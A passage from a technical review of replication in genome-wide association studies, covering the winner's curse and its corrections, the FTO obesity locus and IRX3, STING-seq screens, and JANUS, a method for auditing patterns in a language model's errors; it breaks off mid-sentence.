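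In the study that split its data, only half of the loci significant in the full data were also significant in the discovery set. Many did not pass the more lenient threshold of 10⁻⁶ for entering the replication set. Two of the loci that the split weakened, *ACHE* and *CHRM2*, were also significant in the other team's study, and earlier work on independent data had linked them to resting heart rate. This suggests that splitting the sample hid some real associations. However, the team that split its data also adjusted for resting heart rate, which could have weakened these signals too.

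Huffman also questions how much a split of this kind can confirm. Participants in the two halves of a biobank go through the same data collection, processing and quality control, so the halves can share errors. A separate biobank would be a better check, but no other dataset of comparable size had the exercise test. Combining many small studies would lose power because they differ in their participants and measurements. *Exploring beyond diagnoses in electronic health records to improve discovery*, a review of studies that test variants against many traits at once, finds that researchers usually replicate their results in either a separate biobank or a different group from the same biobank, which is still open to Huffman's objection.

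For common variants, Huffman concludes that journals need not always require strict replication when the first study is this large. Until suitable cohorts exist, they could accept other evidence as an "interim silver standard", such as associations with related traits or signs that a variant affects the activity of a nearby gene. The candidate-gene studies of depression are a reason for caution, since researchers could give plausible biological reasons for genes that turned out to have no detectable effect. But those genes had little statistical evidence behind them, while the biobank loci have already passed a very strict threshold. The biological evidence is needed mainly to help rule out bias. It can do this to some extent, because there is no particular reason to expect a processing error to produce associations mostly near genes that act on the heart.

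Huffman does not extend this leniency to rare variants. Even a very large biobank has few carriers of each variant, and it is unclear what significance threshold rare variants should have to pass. Huffman warns that without greater caution, the field could again produce many false positives, as it did in the candidate-gene era.

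## The winner's curse in genome-wide hits

A threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ keeps out most chance associations, but it also makes the associations that pass look stronger than they are, even when they are real and the researchers have made no mistakes. This bias is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions. If several bidders estimate an item's value with some error and each bids their estimate, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it.

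### How a threshold inflates estimates

Suppose a variant has an expected z-score of 4 and the threshold is again a z of 5.45. The variant is significant only in the 7% of studies where chance adds at least 1.45, so every study that reports an association in the right direction overestimates its strength. Studies with estimates low enough to balance these miss the threshold and don't report the variant.

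For a true mean μ and a threshold c, the average z among significant results is

μ + [φ(μ − c) − φ(μ + c)] / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The fraction is the bias, and its denominator is the probability of a significant result in either direction. For a true mean of 4, the fraction is 0.139/0.0735, or about 1.9, which gives an average reported z of 5.9. The table applies the formula to other true means, as an illustration.

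| True mean z | Power | Average z when significant | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.8 | 93% |
| 4 | 7% | 5.9 | 47% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.1 | 22% |
| 6 | 71% | 6.5 | 8% |
| 7 | 94% | 7.1 | 2% |

Low power makes the bias much worse. It also makes weak and moderate effects hard to tell apart, since the average reported values for true means of 3 and 5 differ by only 0.3.

In *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner’s curse*, Jiang, Gill and colleagues (2022) measured the bias in real data. They split 367,644 UK Biobank participants at random into three equal groups, scanned the first group for variants associated with body mass index, and repeated this for 100 different splits. Some variants barely reached the significance threshold even in their best split. In the splits where these variants were significant, their average effect was 1.5 to 5 times their average across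 all splits. For variants whose lowest p-value was about 10⁻¹³, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.25. All the groups came from the same biobank and went through the same quality control, so differences between studies can't explain the gap.

The list of significant loci also varied widely from split to split. A typical split yielded 39 loci. Across all 100 splits, 359 loci were significant at least once, but only seven every time.

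Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, distinguish significance bias, which comes from reporting only the results that pass a threshold, from ranking bias, which comes from picking the top results. A variant that ranks first among half a million probably ranks there partly by chance, whether or not it is significant. Researchers who follow up their 20 strongest candidates without applying a threshold will therefore still overestimate most of their effects.

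### Follow-up studies that are too small

If researchers trust an inflated estimate, they will recruit too few people for the next stage. For 80% power at a one-sided threshold of 5%, a follow-up study needs an expected z of about 2.49. The expected z grows with the square root of the sample size, so a team that believes the reported 5.9 will calculate that it needs (2.49/5.9)², or 18%, of the original sample. But the true mean was 4, so with that many people the expected z is only 1.69 and the power is about 52%. Nearly half of such studies would fail to replicate a real association. The team needed 39% of the original sample, more than twice as many people as it recruited.

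The damage is smaller when the first study had good power. If the true mean is 6 and the team trusts the average reported value of 6.5, the follow-up study has 74% power.

*The projack* lists two further harms: researchers may attribute too much of a disease to the variants they found, and they may declare a variant "not replicated" because they expected an unrealistically large effect. Its example is ten variants from a scan of 1,350 people with psoriasis and 1,400 without it, which the original team retested in 5,000 people with the disease and 5,000 without. All ten odds ratios were closer to 1 in the larger sample. The strongest, at 2.78, shrank comparatively little, as expected for a variant well above the threshold.

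### How much failed replication the bias explains

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, tested whether the winner's curse could explain why so many genome-wide findings fail to replicate. They collected 332 papers that had attempted replication for quantitative traits, which are measured on a scale rather than diagnosed, and kept the 100 that reported enough data and met their other criteria. These papers had tested 1,652 independent loci in a second sample.

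For each locus, Palmer and Pe'er calculated the second sample's power to detect the effect at p < 0.05. Using the effects as published, they expected 1,498 loci to replicate (91%). After correcting the effects for the winner's curse, they expected 888 (54%). In fact 793 replicated (48%). The correction therefore accounts for 610 of the 705 missing replications, or 87%.

They traced the rest to two problems. Thirteen papers had tested for replication in people of a different continental ancestry, whose linkage patterns differ. Another 48 gave a single sample size for all variants, although some variants had data from fewer people, so the power looked higher than it was. In the remaining 39 papers, with 707 loci, the corrected effects predicted 458 replications and 457 occurred.

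This agreement is impressive, but it covers only 12% of the 332 papers Palmer and Pe'er collected. At least 58% did not report enough data to check their replication claims. Palmer and Pe'er also acknowledge that ancestry and sample-size reporting could be proxies for other differences between the papers.

Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, reanalysed the same 100 papers and attributed less to the winner's curse. Their model of the winner's curse alone predicted 973 replications, but they counted 726, requiring the effect to point in the same direction in both samples. Adding a term for other differences between the first and second studies lowered the prediction to 762. This close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because they fitted the added term to the same replication results.

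In their simulations, where the studies differed only by chance, the correction that Palmer and Pe'er had used predicted too few replications when genetic effects were larger. Some of the failures attributed to the winner's curse may therefore have had other causes, and the match between 458 and 457 may be partly luck. Even so, the winner's curse explains most of the shortfall in both analyses.

Zou and colleagues found no single factor that explained the remaining failures. Among 21 large studies, matching the ancestry of the two samples made no significant difference. A diet study had the highest estimated share of other differences. It combined two all-female groups and one all-male group, each with a different questionnaire.

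### Correcting the estimate without new data

Palmer and Pe'er used a correction from Prentice and Zhong (2008), *Bias-reduced estimators and confidence intervals for odds ratios*. It is a conditional likelihood method, which estimates the true effect that best explains the observed result, given that the result was significant. In practice, this means solving the formula above for the true mean whose average significant z equals the observed z. An observed z of 5.9 is corrected to 4, and 6.5 to about 6.

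This correction is very unstable close to the threshold. By the same formula, an observed z of 5.9 becomes 4, one of 5.7 becomes 2, and one of 5.6 becomes 0.5, even though a difference of 0.3 between two observed values can easily be chance. Prentice and Zhong also proposed weighted versions that combine the corrected and uncorrected estimates, which makes the correction less extreme.

Conditional likelihood treats each variant separately. Empirical Bayes methods instead use the z-scores of all variants, including those that were not significant, to work out how much to shrink each one. The estimate is

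z + d/dz log p(z)

where p(z) is the density of observed z-scores around z. In the upper tail, the density falls as z rises, so the second term is negative and pulls the estimate towards zero. For example, if no variant had an effect, the z-scores would follow a normal curve with a variance of 1, and the formula would shrink every estimate to zero. If the variance were 5, it would shrink each estimate by a fifth. According to *Empirical Bayes Correction for the Winner's Curse in Genetic Association Studies*, this minimises the squared error if researchers know the tails of the distribution accurately.

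The bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the selection on simulated or resampled data. The version in *BR-squared* (2011) needs participants' individual genetic records. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) introduces a version that needs only each variant's estimated effect and standard error. This version treats the estimates as true, adds new random error to each, and ranks the variants again. The new top-ranked values exceed the values they came from, and the excess shows how much to subtract from the original estimates.

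Forde and colleagues compared these methods in simulations and in UK Biobank data on body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes. For each real trait, they split participants into two halves of about 166,000, corrected the estimates from one half, and compared them with estimates from the other. They judged the methods mainly by squared error, which includes both the remaining bias and any variability that a correction adds.

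Conditional likelihood often did worse than no correction, especially in simulations with 300,000 people. In five of the six real datasets, at least one of its three versions increased the error. These versions came from *Estimating odds ratios in genome scans*, which found that they helped most with modest effects. Forde and colleagues found some support for them in simulations with 30,000 people and many small effects, where power is low and the bias is severe, but even there the versions tended to overcorrect.

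The bootstrap was among the most consistent methods. It reduced the root mean squared error of significant effects by 15% on average in the simulations with linkage, and the mean squared error by about 40% for body mass index and height. Empirical Bayes often did about as well, and two versions of it were the most consistent methods in simulations without linkage. But it depends on the far tails of the distribution, which contain few variants. Linkage makes this harder because one strong signal can produce a cluster of high z-scores that can be fitted as a separate peak. *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse* (Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a simpler method, which adjusts the p-values for multiple testing and converts them back into z-scores. It performed similarly to the bootstrap, and Forde and colleagues found no clear overall winner among the three.

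All of these methods can fail when a scan finds only a few signals. One half of the diabetes data had 31 significant variants, but because of linkage they represented only about two independent signals. 29 of the variants happened to have larger effects in the other half, so every method that shrank the estimates made them worse. Forde and colleagues suggest using empirical Bayes, the bootstrap or Bigdeli and colleagues' method only when a scan finds at least 30 independent significant signals.

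### Using separate data for the test and the estimate

An independent second sample avoids the problem for any number of signals. Chance errors in the scan do not carry over to new people, so the new estimate is right on average, provided researchers report it for every variant they followed up. If no second cohort exists, they have to keep some participants out of the scan, which lowers its power and gives a noisier estimate from the smaller sample. To waste less data, Jiang and colleagues propose scanning 90% of the participants, estimating the effects in the other 10%, and repeating this until each tenth has been used once for estimation.

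Joint analysis gains power by pooling data from the scan and the follow-up study, but this also leaves part of the scan's bias in the effect estimate. If the scan overestimates an effect by 47% and a follow-up study of the same size gets it right on average, the pooled estimate is about 24% too high. A larger follow-up study would reduce the bias further but not remove it.

Bowden and Dudbridge point out that the scan data alone cannot give an unbiased estimate of the top-ranked effect. They devised an unbiased estimate that uses both stages, correcting the pooled estimate with the scan results of the variants ranked just above and just below. They applied it to ten variants from a scan for type 1 diabetes, with about 2,000 patients and 3,000 healthy people, and a follow-up study about twice as large. One variant had an odds ratio of 1.33 in the scan and 1.00 in the follow-up study. The pooled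 estimate was 1.10, which suggests a small effect, while the unbiased estimate was 1.00.

In their simulations, this estimator always had a lower mean squared error than an estimate from the follow-up data alone, and the improvement was largest when the follow-up study was small compared with the scan. But it sometimes had a higher error than the ordinary pooled estimate, because removing the bias made it more variable. Bowden and Dudbridge still prefer it because overestimates can lead researchers to pursue associations that are not worth following up. Their method assumes that variants are independent. Robertson, Prevost and Bowden (2016) later removed this restriction in *Accounting for selection and correlation*.

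Estimates from new data can also be biased if researchers use those data to decide which variants to report. In the earlier worked example of joint analysis, each stage had half of the sample and the variant's expected joint z was 6. When the variant passes the joint test, its joint z is about 8% too high on average. Its stage-two estimate is also about 8% too high, because upward random error in stage two helped it pass. Bowden and Dudbridge excluded designs with this second round of selection, so their estimator does not correct for it. A team can still use joint analysis to decide which associations are real, but to measure their size without this bias, it needs a third sample not used in that decision.

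## The FTO obesity locus: from statistical signal to causal gene

A replicated association, even one with an accurate effect size, does not identify the variant that causes it or the gene that variant affects. Geneticists have worked on this problem for years at the locus most strongly associated with obesity, which lies inside a gene called *FTO*.

### The 2007 discovery

The association between *FTO* and obesity was found in a search for diabetes genes. Frayling, Timpson and colleagues (2007), in *A Common Variant in the FTO Gene Is Associated with Body Mass*, tested 490,032 variants in 1,924 British people with type 2 diabetes and 2,938 controls. A variant in *FTO* had an odds ratio of 1.27 for diabetes (p = 5 × 10⁻⁸). The odds ratio shrank to 1.15 in a second sample of about 9,100 people, as the winner's curse would predict. When the team adjusted for body mass index (BMI, weight divided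 by height squared), the association with diabetes disappeared. The variant therefore seemed to raise the risk of diabetes by raising body weight.

The association with BMI replicated in 13 cohorts with 38,759 participants. Adults with two copies of the risk version, about 16% of the population, weighed about 3 kg more than adults with none and had 1.67 times the odds of obesity. The p-value across all the adult studies was 3 × 10⁻³⁵, and correcting the original scan for ancestry made no difference, so chance and population stratification were no longer plausible explanations.

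The signal came from a cluster of at least 46 correlated variants spread over 47,000 DNA letters within *FTO*. Almost all of this stretch consists of introns, the parts of a gene that cells cut out before making a protein. Frayling and colleagues sequenced the protein-coding parts of *FTO* in 47 very obese people and found no clear candidate for the cause. They left open whether the variants acted on *FTO*, the gene next to it or more distant genes.

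Others were less cautious. *Gene-Diet Interactions in Childhood Obesity* (2011) describes *FTO* as the first gene found to contribute to common obesity. This was a natural assumption because *FTO* is most active in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates appetite, and its activity there changes with fasting and feeding. Experiments seemed to confirm this, since mice without the gene stayed lean and mice with extra copies ate more and became obese.

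But these experiments show only that changing *FTO* can change body weight, not that the obesity variants change *FTO*. *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* (2022) reports that studies of human tissue found no link between the variants and the gene's activity. Steering a language model can mislead in the same way, because amplifying a direction can change a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it.

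### A distant gene

Variants outside the protein-coding parts of genes often act through enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. The gene can be far away, because DNA folds and brings distant stretches into contact. In 2014 researchers mapped these contacts in humans, mice and zebrafish. They found that the obesity-associated region touches the start of *IRX3*, a gene at least several hundred thousand DNA letters away that helps control early development.

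The region also touched the starting point of *FTO*, so contact alone could not show which of the two genes was responsible. But in human brain tissue, the obesity variants were associated with the activity of *IRX3*, not *FTO*. Mice without *Irx3* weighed 25–30% less than normal, mostly because they had less fat. Blocking the gene only in the hypothalamus produced similar changes, which suggested that it affected weight through its activity in the brain.

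This was better evidence than there was for *FTO*, because it connected the variants to *IRX3* as well as *IRX3* to body weight. But the connection between the variants and *IRX3* was an association, and because of linkage, it was still unclear which variant was responsible.

### Narrowing 89 variants to one

Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, started from 89 common variants in strong linkage. To find out where these variants act, they looked at maps of active DNA in 127 cell types and found that the region contained an unusually long enhancer in fat-cell precursors. They then ran a reporter assay, which involves attaching a piece of DNA to a gene whose product glows and measuring the light. In fat cells, the risk version of the enhancer was 2.4 times as active as the other. In brain cells, the enhancers were much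 shorter and the two versions did not differ.

Eight genes lay in the same folded stretch of chromosome. Claussnitzer and colleagues measured their activity in fat-cell precursors from 20 people with two copies of the risk version and 18 with none. *IRX3* and a related gene nearby, *IRX5*, were more active in the risk carriers. Whole fat tissue didn't show this difference, because precursors make up only a small part of it.

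The team chose among the variants by comparing the region across species and looking for conserved groups of sites where regulatory proteins bind. The highest-scoring variant was rs1421085, where the risk version has the letter C instead of T. Changing only this letter made the enhancer more active in the reporter assay. A protein from fat cells bound to the T version but not the C version, which suggested that the risk version had lost the binding site for a repressor, a protein that reduces gene activity.

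The best candidate was a repressor called ARID5B. When the team reduced ARID5B in cells with the T version, *IRX3* and *IRX5* became as active as in risk carriers. Reducing it in cells with the C version had no effect, as expected if ARID5B already could not bind there.

Claussnitzer and colleagues concluded that the C version stops ARID5B from repressing the enhancer, and that this doubles the activity of *IRX3* and *IRX5* in developing fat cells. More of the cells then become white fat cells, which store energy, and fewer become beige ones, which can burn it as heat.

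### Editing, reversal and rescue

Most of the evidence about the variant so far came from comparisons between people or from DNA outside its normal place in the genome. The team then used CRISPR–Cas9, which cuts DNA at a chosen site, to change the letter in living human fat-cell precursors.

| Edit | Result | Alternative it argues against |
|---|---|---|
| T to C in non-risk cells | *IRX3* and *IRX5* activity doubled | A linked variant causes the difference |
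| C back to T in the same cells | Activity fell again | The editing procedure caused the change |
| C to T in risk cells | Activity fell to the non-risk level | The letter matters only alongside the non-risk versions of its neighbours |
| C to T in risk cells lacking ARID5B | Activity did not fall | The letter acts independently of ARID5B |

Editing changes only one of the 89 linked variants, so the first edit shows that the C is enough to raise the activity of the two genes, at least in these cells.

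Reversing the edit helps rule out side effects as the explanation for the result. CRISPR can cut DNA in unintended places, and cells that survive the procedure may differ from cells that don't. These effects would probably remain after the team restored the original letter.

Repairing risk cells is called a rescue because it restores a function the cells had lost. Removing the C lowered the genes' activity even though the other risk variants remained, so the C is needed for the difference. The repaired cells also produced seven times as much heat. Reducing *IRX3* or *IRX5* directly in risk cells had a similar effect on heat production, which supports the last step of the proposed mechanism. However, the repair experiment used cells from one patient, so it doesn't show how much the effect varies between people.

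### From cells to bodies

A sevenfold change in heat production seems large next to a difference of about 3 kg in body weight. Frayling and colleagues estimated that their variant, which is in linkage with rs1421085, accounts for only about 1% of the variation in BMI. Experiments on isolated fat cells leave out appetite, nerve supply and circulating hormones. In a person, other tissues may compensate for a change in fat cells, and a variant that affects fat cells may also affect the brain, but these experiments cannot measure either effect.

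Claussnitzer and colleagues also studied mice with a disruptive form of the Irx3 protein in their fat tissue. These mice had a 57% lower proportion of body fat than normal mice. They burned more energy but did not eat less or move more. In mice with the disruptive protein in the hypothalamus, the reduction was 19%. These results suggest that Irx3 affects body fat more through fat tissue than through the brain. However, the disruptive protein in fat tissue had a stronger effect than removing *Irx3* from the whole body. It may therefore do more than block Irx3, so the 57% is a poor guide to the gene's normal role.

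Laber, Forcisi and colleagues, including Claussnitzer, ran a more direct test in *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* (2021). They deleted 82 DNA letters around the matching site in mice, a stretch that contains none of the other linked variants. On a high-fat diet, males with the deletion gained slightly less weight and fat than normal males. The deletion made no difference in females or in males on a low-fat diet.

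The deletion reduced *Irx3* activity by about a third in precursors from fat under the skin but raised it by half in precursors from fat around the internal organs. It had no detectable effect on *Irx3* or *Irx5* in the hypothalamus, or on *Fto* in any tissue tested. These results support the link to *IRX3* and *IRX5*, but deleting a whole site is different from changing one letter, and mice may differ from people.

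### What remains disputed

Researchers even disagree about the direction of *IRX3*'s effect. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* (2017) found that the gene helps white fat cells become more like beige ones, the opposite of what Claussnitzer and colleagues reported. It also found less *IRX3* activity in fat from 21 obese people than in fat from nine people of normal weight. But that comparison used whole tissue, in which Claussnitzer and colleagues had seen no effect of the variant, and obesity itself could have changed the gene's activity.

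The same study looked for rare variants that alter the IRX3 protein and found them in 19 of 861 obese people and 9 of 916 lean ones (p = 0.038). The first of its two stages contributed five of the obese carriers and none of the lean ones. The second stage alone, with 14 carriers among 634 obese people and 9 among 697 lean ones, gives a p-value of about 0.2. These results weakly support a protective role for *IRX3*.

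The relevant tissue is also uncertain. *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* (2023) reports that beige fat cells with the risk version produce less heat, which fits the fat-cell explanation. But it also cites studies linking the risk version to eating more in European and Japanese populations, which would fit an effect on the brain. *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression* (2016) describes the effect on people's eating as subtle. *IRX3* and *IRX5* could also act in the brain, and *Irx3 and Irx5* (2021) reviews their part in forming new nerve cells in the hypothalamus after birth.

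*Complete re-sequencing of a 2Mb topological domain encompassing the FTO/IRXB genes* (2015) found a second obesity-associated region near *IRX5*, and Laber and colleagues think the locus probably works through several variants and organs. *FTO* may still affect human body weight, as it does in mice, but there is little evidence that the obesity variants act through it. The evidence that rs1421085 changes *IRX3* and *IRX5* in developing fat cells is much stronger than the evidence that these changes account for most of the weight difference between people.

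### Testing hundreds of loci at once

Eight years passed between the discovery of the *FTO* signal and the edited cells. Genome-wide studies have found thousands of associations, so researchers needed a faster way to test them. One approach is to give each fragment a different DNA barcode, so that reporter assays can test thousands of fragments in one dish. This shows which fragments can act as enhancers, but not which genes they control in their normal place in the genome.

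In 2023, Morris, Caragine and colleagues introduced STING-seq in *Discovery of target genes and pathways at GWAS loci*. The method tests enhancers in their normal place in the genome. Using results from large genome-wide studies of blood traits, such as white cell count, the team statistically estimated which of the linked variants at each locus were most likely to be causal. They selected 543 variants, at 254 loci, that overlapped signs of enhancer activity.

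They then silenced the DNA around each variant in a line of blood-precursor cells. Short RNA guides directed a silencing protein to these sites. Cells received a median of 13 guides each, so one cell could help test several sites. They measured gene activity in 46,583 individual cells and compared cells with and without a given guide.

Silencing changed the activity of at least one nearby gene for 134 of the 539 candidate elements tested, at a false discovery rate of 5%. These elements lay in 91 loci and affected 124 genes. The target was usually the nearest gene, but ten targets were the second nearest and eight were further away. Physical contact, the first evidence for *IRX3*, implicated the same gene as silencing for only 32 of the 134 elements.

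The screen also identified variants that were probably associated only through linkage. At one locus for red blood cell size, silencing the site with the strongest association did not change the activity of any gene, but silencing a second candidate site reduced the activity of *MAPKAPK2*. At another locus, six of the nine sites tested near the gene *PTPRC* affected it. Two of the variants at the other three sites were in very strong linkage with variants at sites that affected the gene.

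A site with no detected target may still matter in another type of cell, as the *FTO* enhancer showed a difference between the two versions only in fat cells. Silencing also affects a stretch of DNA around a variant, not just the single letter that the variant changes. Morris and colleagues therefore used a more precise tool, base editing, to insert 46 variants at sites that had already passed the silencing screen. Only three had a statistically significant effect on the expected gene. The team attributes the low yield to inefficient editing, small effects and sparse measurements, so the other 43 results are weak evidence against those variants.

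In one of the three cases, silencing the site reduced the activity of the gene *APPBP2* by about 27%, but inserting the variant raised it by about 67%. Silencing had found the right gene but would have suggested that the variant lowers its activity, a serious error for anyone designing a drug.

STING-seq screens many loci with the intervention that confirmed a single one, so its hits also need confirmation. Morris and colleagues caution that finding a target gene does not prove that the gene causes the association with the blood trait. They measured gene and protein activity in cells, not blood counts in people, and recommend adding screens that measure how the cells behave.

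### Genetic evidence and drug development

Drug development is a practical test of whether genetic associations lead to useful causes. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) examined 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease. It counted a pair as having genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait, which was true of 7.3% of pairs. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from the first phase of clinical trials to an approved drug.

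This comparison is observational, and fields of medicine with more genetic evidence also tend to have higher success rates. But that cannot explain the whole difference, because genetic support was associated with greater success within nearly all of the 17 fields, and with more than double the success rate in 11 of them. Most of the genetic evidence emerged after drug development had begun, so companies had rarely chosen targets because of it. The figure of 2.6 may therefore not predict how well companies would do if they used genetic evidence to choose targets.

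The advantage of support from genome-wide studies grew with confidence that researchers had matched the variant to the right gene, while the size of the variant's effect made little difference. A drug can change a gene's activity far more than a common variant does, so even a weak association can lead to a useful target if researchers identify the right gene.

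## Holdout checks for patterns in a model's errors

The *FTO* team could edit a variant to test whether it was the cause. Many audits of AI models stop before that step, at an association that holds up in new data. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduced one such procedure, JANUS, which looks for properties of test questions, such as a long input, that go with a language model's errors. Like a genome-wide study with a replication cohort but no laboratory work, JANUS cannot show what causes an error. It does not look for hidden objectives either, but it is useful here mainly because Repantis and colleagues measured how often its two stages report false patterns and how often they miss real ones.

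### How JANUS works

For its main test, the team wrote 160 questions that required Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to find a renewal code in a document made of linked tables. In the easier questions, one table gave the code for each project, while in the harder ones the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model got 58 of the 160 wrong. One wrong answer was the vendor's key, as if the model had stopped after the first lookup.

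1. **List the candidates.** Auditors write down yes/no properties of the questions before they see any errors in the audit data. Here there were ten: a long chain of lookups, an indirect question, rows with confusingly similar names, needed rows near the ends of their tables, tables written as running text, and five combinations of these.
2. **Split the questions.** Half go into a discovery set and half into a holdout set.
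3. **Measure each property.** In the discovery set, auditors subtract the error rate of questions without the property from that of questions with it.
4. **Make decoys.** They take a property, shuffle its yes/no labels among the questions, and measure the difference again. A decoy has as many "yes" questions as the original, but any link with the errors is now due to chance.
5. **Set a threshold.** They choose the smallest difference τ at which the estimated share of false patterns is at most 10%.
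6. **Check the holdout set.** A pattern counts as confirmed if the difference has the same sign there and is at least 10 percentage points.

The estimate in step 5 is

(L/K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

where L is the number of real properties, K is the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of each with a difference of at least τ in either direction. With 10 properties and 200 decoys, each decoy that passes stands for 0.05 false patterns. If six properties pass, up to 12 decoys can pass as well, since 0.05 × 12 / 6 = 0.10.

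### Six patterns in one audit, none in two others

JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties in this audit.

| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Difference in discovery set | Difference in holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +0.67 | +0.48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +0.44 | +0.34 |
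| Long chain and similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +0.27 | +0.42 |
| Long chain and running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Needed rows near the ends | 22.5% | 50.0% | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The three largest differences shrank in the holdout set, as expected from the winner's curse, but the other three grew. The average size of the differences fell only from 0.41 to 0.38. With 80 questions in each set, chance could explain all of these changes.

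Five of the six patterns involve the long chain, and Repantis and colleagues treat them as one finding. Of the 80 long-chain questions, the 40 in running text had a published error rate of 57.5%, so the rate for the other 40 must have been 72.5%. Running text therefore went with fewer errors among long-chain questions, even though "long chain and running text" passed both stages as a pattern of more errors. Long-chain questions with similar names also had a lower error rate than those without (62.5% against 67.5%). These combinations passed because they contain the long chain, much as a harmless genetic variant can replicate because it is inherited with a causal one.

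The team also split the same answers in 200 other ways. The long chain passed in all 200 splits, and the weakest of the six passed in 132. This shows how much the results depend on the split, but it isn't a replication because the model answered no new questions.

JANUS confirmed no error patterns on two public benchmarks. The model got 66 of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. On LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions about long documents, it got 59 wrong of the 115 that met the team's length and format limits. None of the seven properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 tested on LongBench v2 passed even the discovery stage. SliceLine, an existing method that searches for groups of questions with high error rates, found groups in LongBench v2 with error rates of 85–93%. A method that can try many combinations on 115 questions can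 easily find such groups by chance.

### How often JANUS reports false patterns

To measure false reports, the team shuffled the model's errors among the questions, so that no property was truly linked to the errors, and reran both stages. They did this 50,000 times for each audit. For comparison, they replaced the decoys with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values of all L candidates from smallest to largest and accepts the first r, where r is the highest rank whose p-value is at most 0.10 × r/L. The table gives the share of runs with at least one false pattern.

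| Audit | JANUS, after discovery | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, after discovery | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own questions | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. Each decoy that passes there stands for 0.41 false patterns, so a single property can pass only if it beats all 100 decoys. But if no pattern is real, the properties and decoys are like 141 draws from the same distribution, and the largest is a property 41 times in 141, or 29% of the time. The measured rate is a little lower, probably because the properties overlap and a tie with a decoy counts against them.

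Researchers who identify proteins met this problem earlier. They match measurements against a database of real sequences and against decoys, usually made by reversing or shuffling the real ones. *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2015) considers a search with equal numbers of real sequences and decoys in which every match is wrong. Half the time, the best match is a real sequence. If only that match is accepted, no decoy has scored as high, so the estimated share of false findings is zero when the true share is 100%. The paper proves that adding 1 to the decoy count fixes this, provided that wrong matches are independent and equally likely to be real sequences or decoys.

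JANUS's formula does not add the 1. If it did, at least five properties would have to pass together on LongBench v2, or the team would need at least 410 decoys for one to pass alone. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses the correction. It gives each latent an artificial copy, called a knockoff, and selected 129 of 512 latents that predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than their copies did. Knockoffs also reproduce the correlations between latents, which JANUS's shuffling ignores, but the guarantee depends on the copies imitating the latents well. The paper modelled the latents with a normal distribution, which is a rough fit because their values are often zero.

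Increasing the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 also lowered the share of LongBench v2 runs with a false discovery to 9.8% and the share with a false confirmation to 3.7%. Decoys need no new answers from the model, so there is little reason to use only 100. They may be unnecessary for yes/no properties, because researchers can calculate an exact p-value for each property. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected the same six patterns as JANUS from the team's own questions and none from the benchmarks, and Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS is better. Two of the six patterns were borderline, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.06.

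The holdout check removed well over half of the false reports, but it is lenient for a second stage. Suppose 60 holdout questions divide evenly on some property and the model gets half of them wrong. The difference in error rates then varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a false pattern will show a difference of at least 10 points in the predicted direction about 22% of the time. False patterns based on rare properties will do so more often, because small groups have noisier error rates.

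In a separate analysis of LongBench v2 without a proper first stage, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points in the discovery set. Three of these also passed the holdout check, no more than would be expected by chance. Only one of the 20 exceeded the 95th percentile of the decoys, and its difference shrank from −0.36 in the discovery set to −0.05 in the holdout set.

### What "nothing confirmed" means

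The team measured power by simulating audits in which one property, present in half of the questions, raised the error rate from a base of 40%. When the increase was 15 points, JANUS confirmed the property in 8.7% of simulations of the team's own audit, 9.7% of those for MuSiQue and 3.8% of those for LongBench v2. Power reached 80% only when the increase was about 36 to 37 points for the team's own audit and MuSiQue, and 46 to 47 points for LongBench v2. On LongBench v2, JANUS is less likely to confirm a real 15-point difference than to confirm a false pattern when no property affects the error rate.

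A null result from such an audit is therefore very weak evidence. With 3.8% power, failing to confirm a property lowers the odds of a 15-point effect by only about 4%, compared with about 80% if the audit had 80% power.

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends other methods for showing that an effect is absent. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that matters, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. One way is to check whether a 90% confidence interval contains only effects smaller than that. With 60 holdout questions, the interval would extend about 21 points on either side of the estimate, so even an observed difference of zero could not rule out a real difference of 10 points. Ruling that out would take about 270 questions, even if the observed difference were zero.

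Repantis and colleagues give a formula for planning the size of the holdout set:

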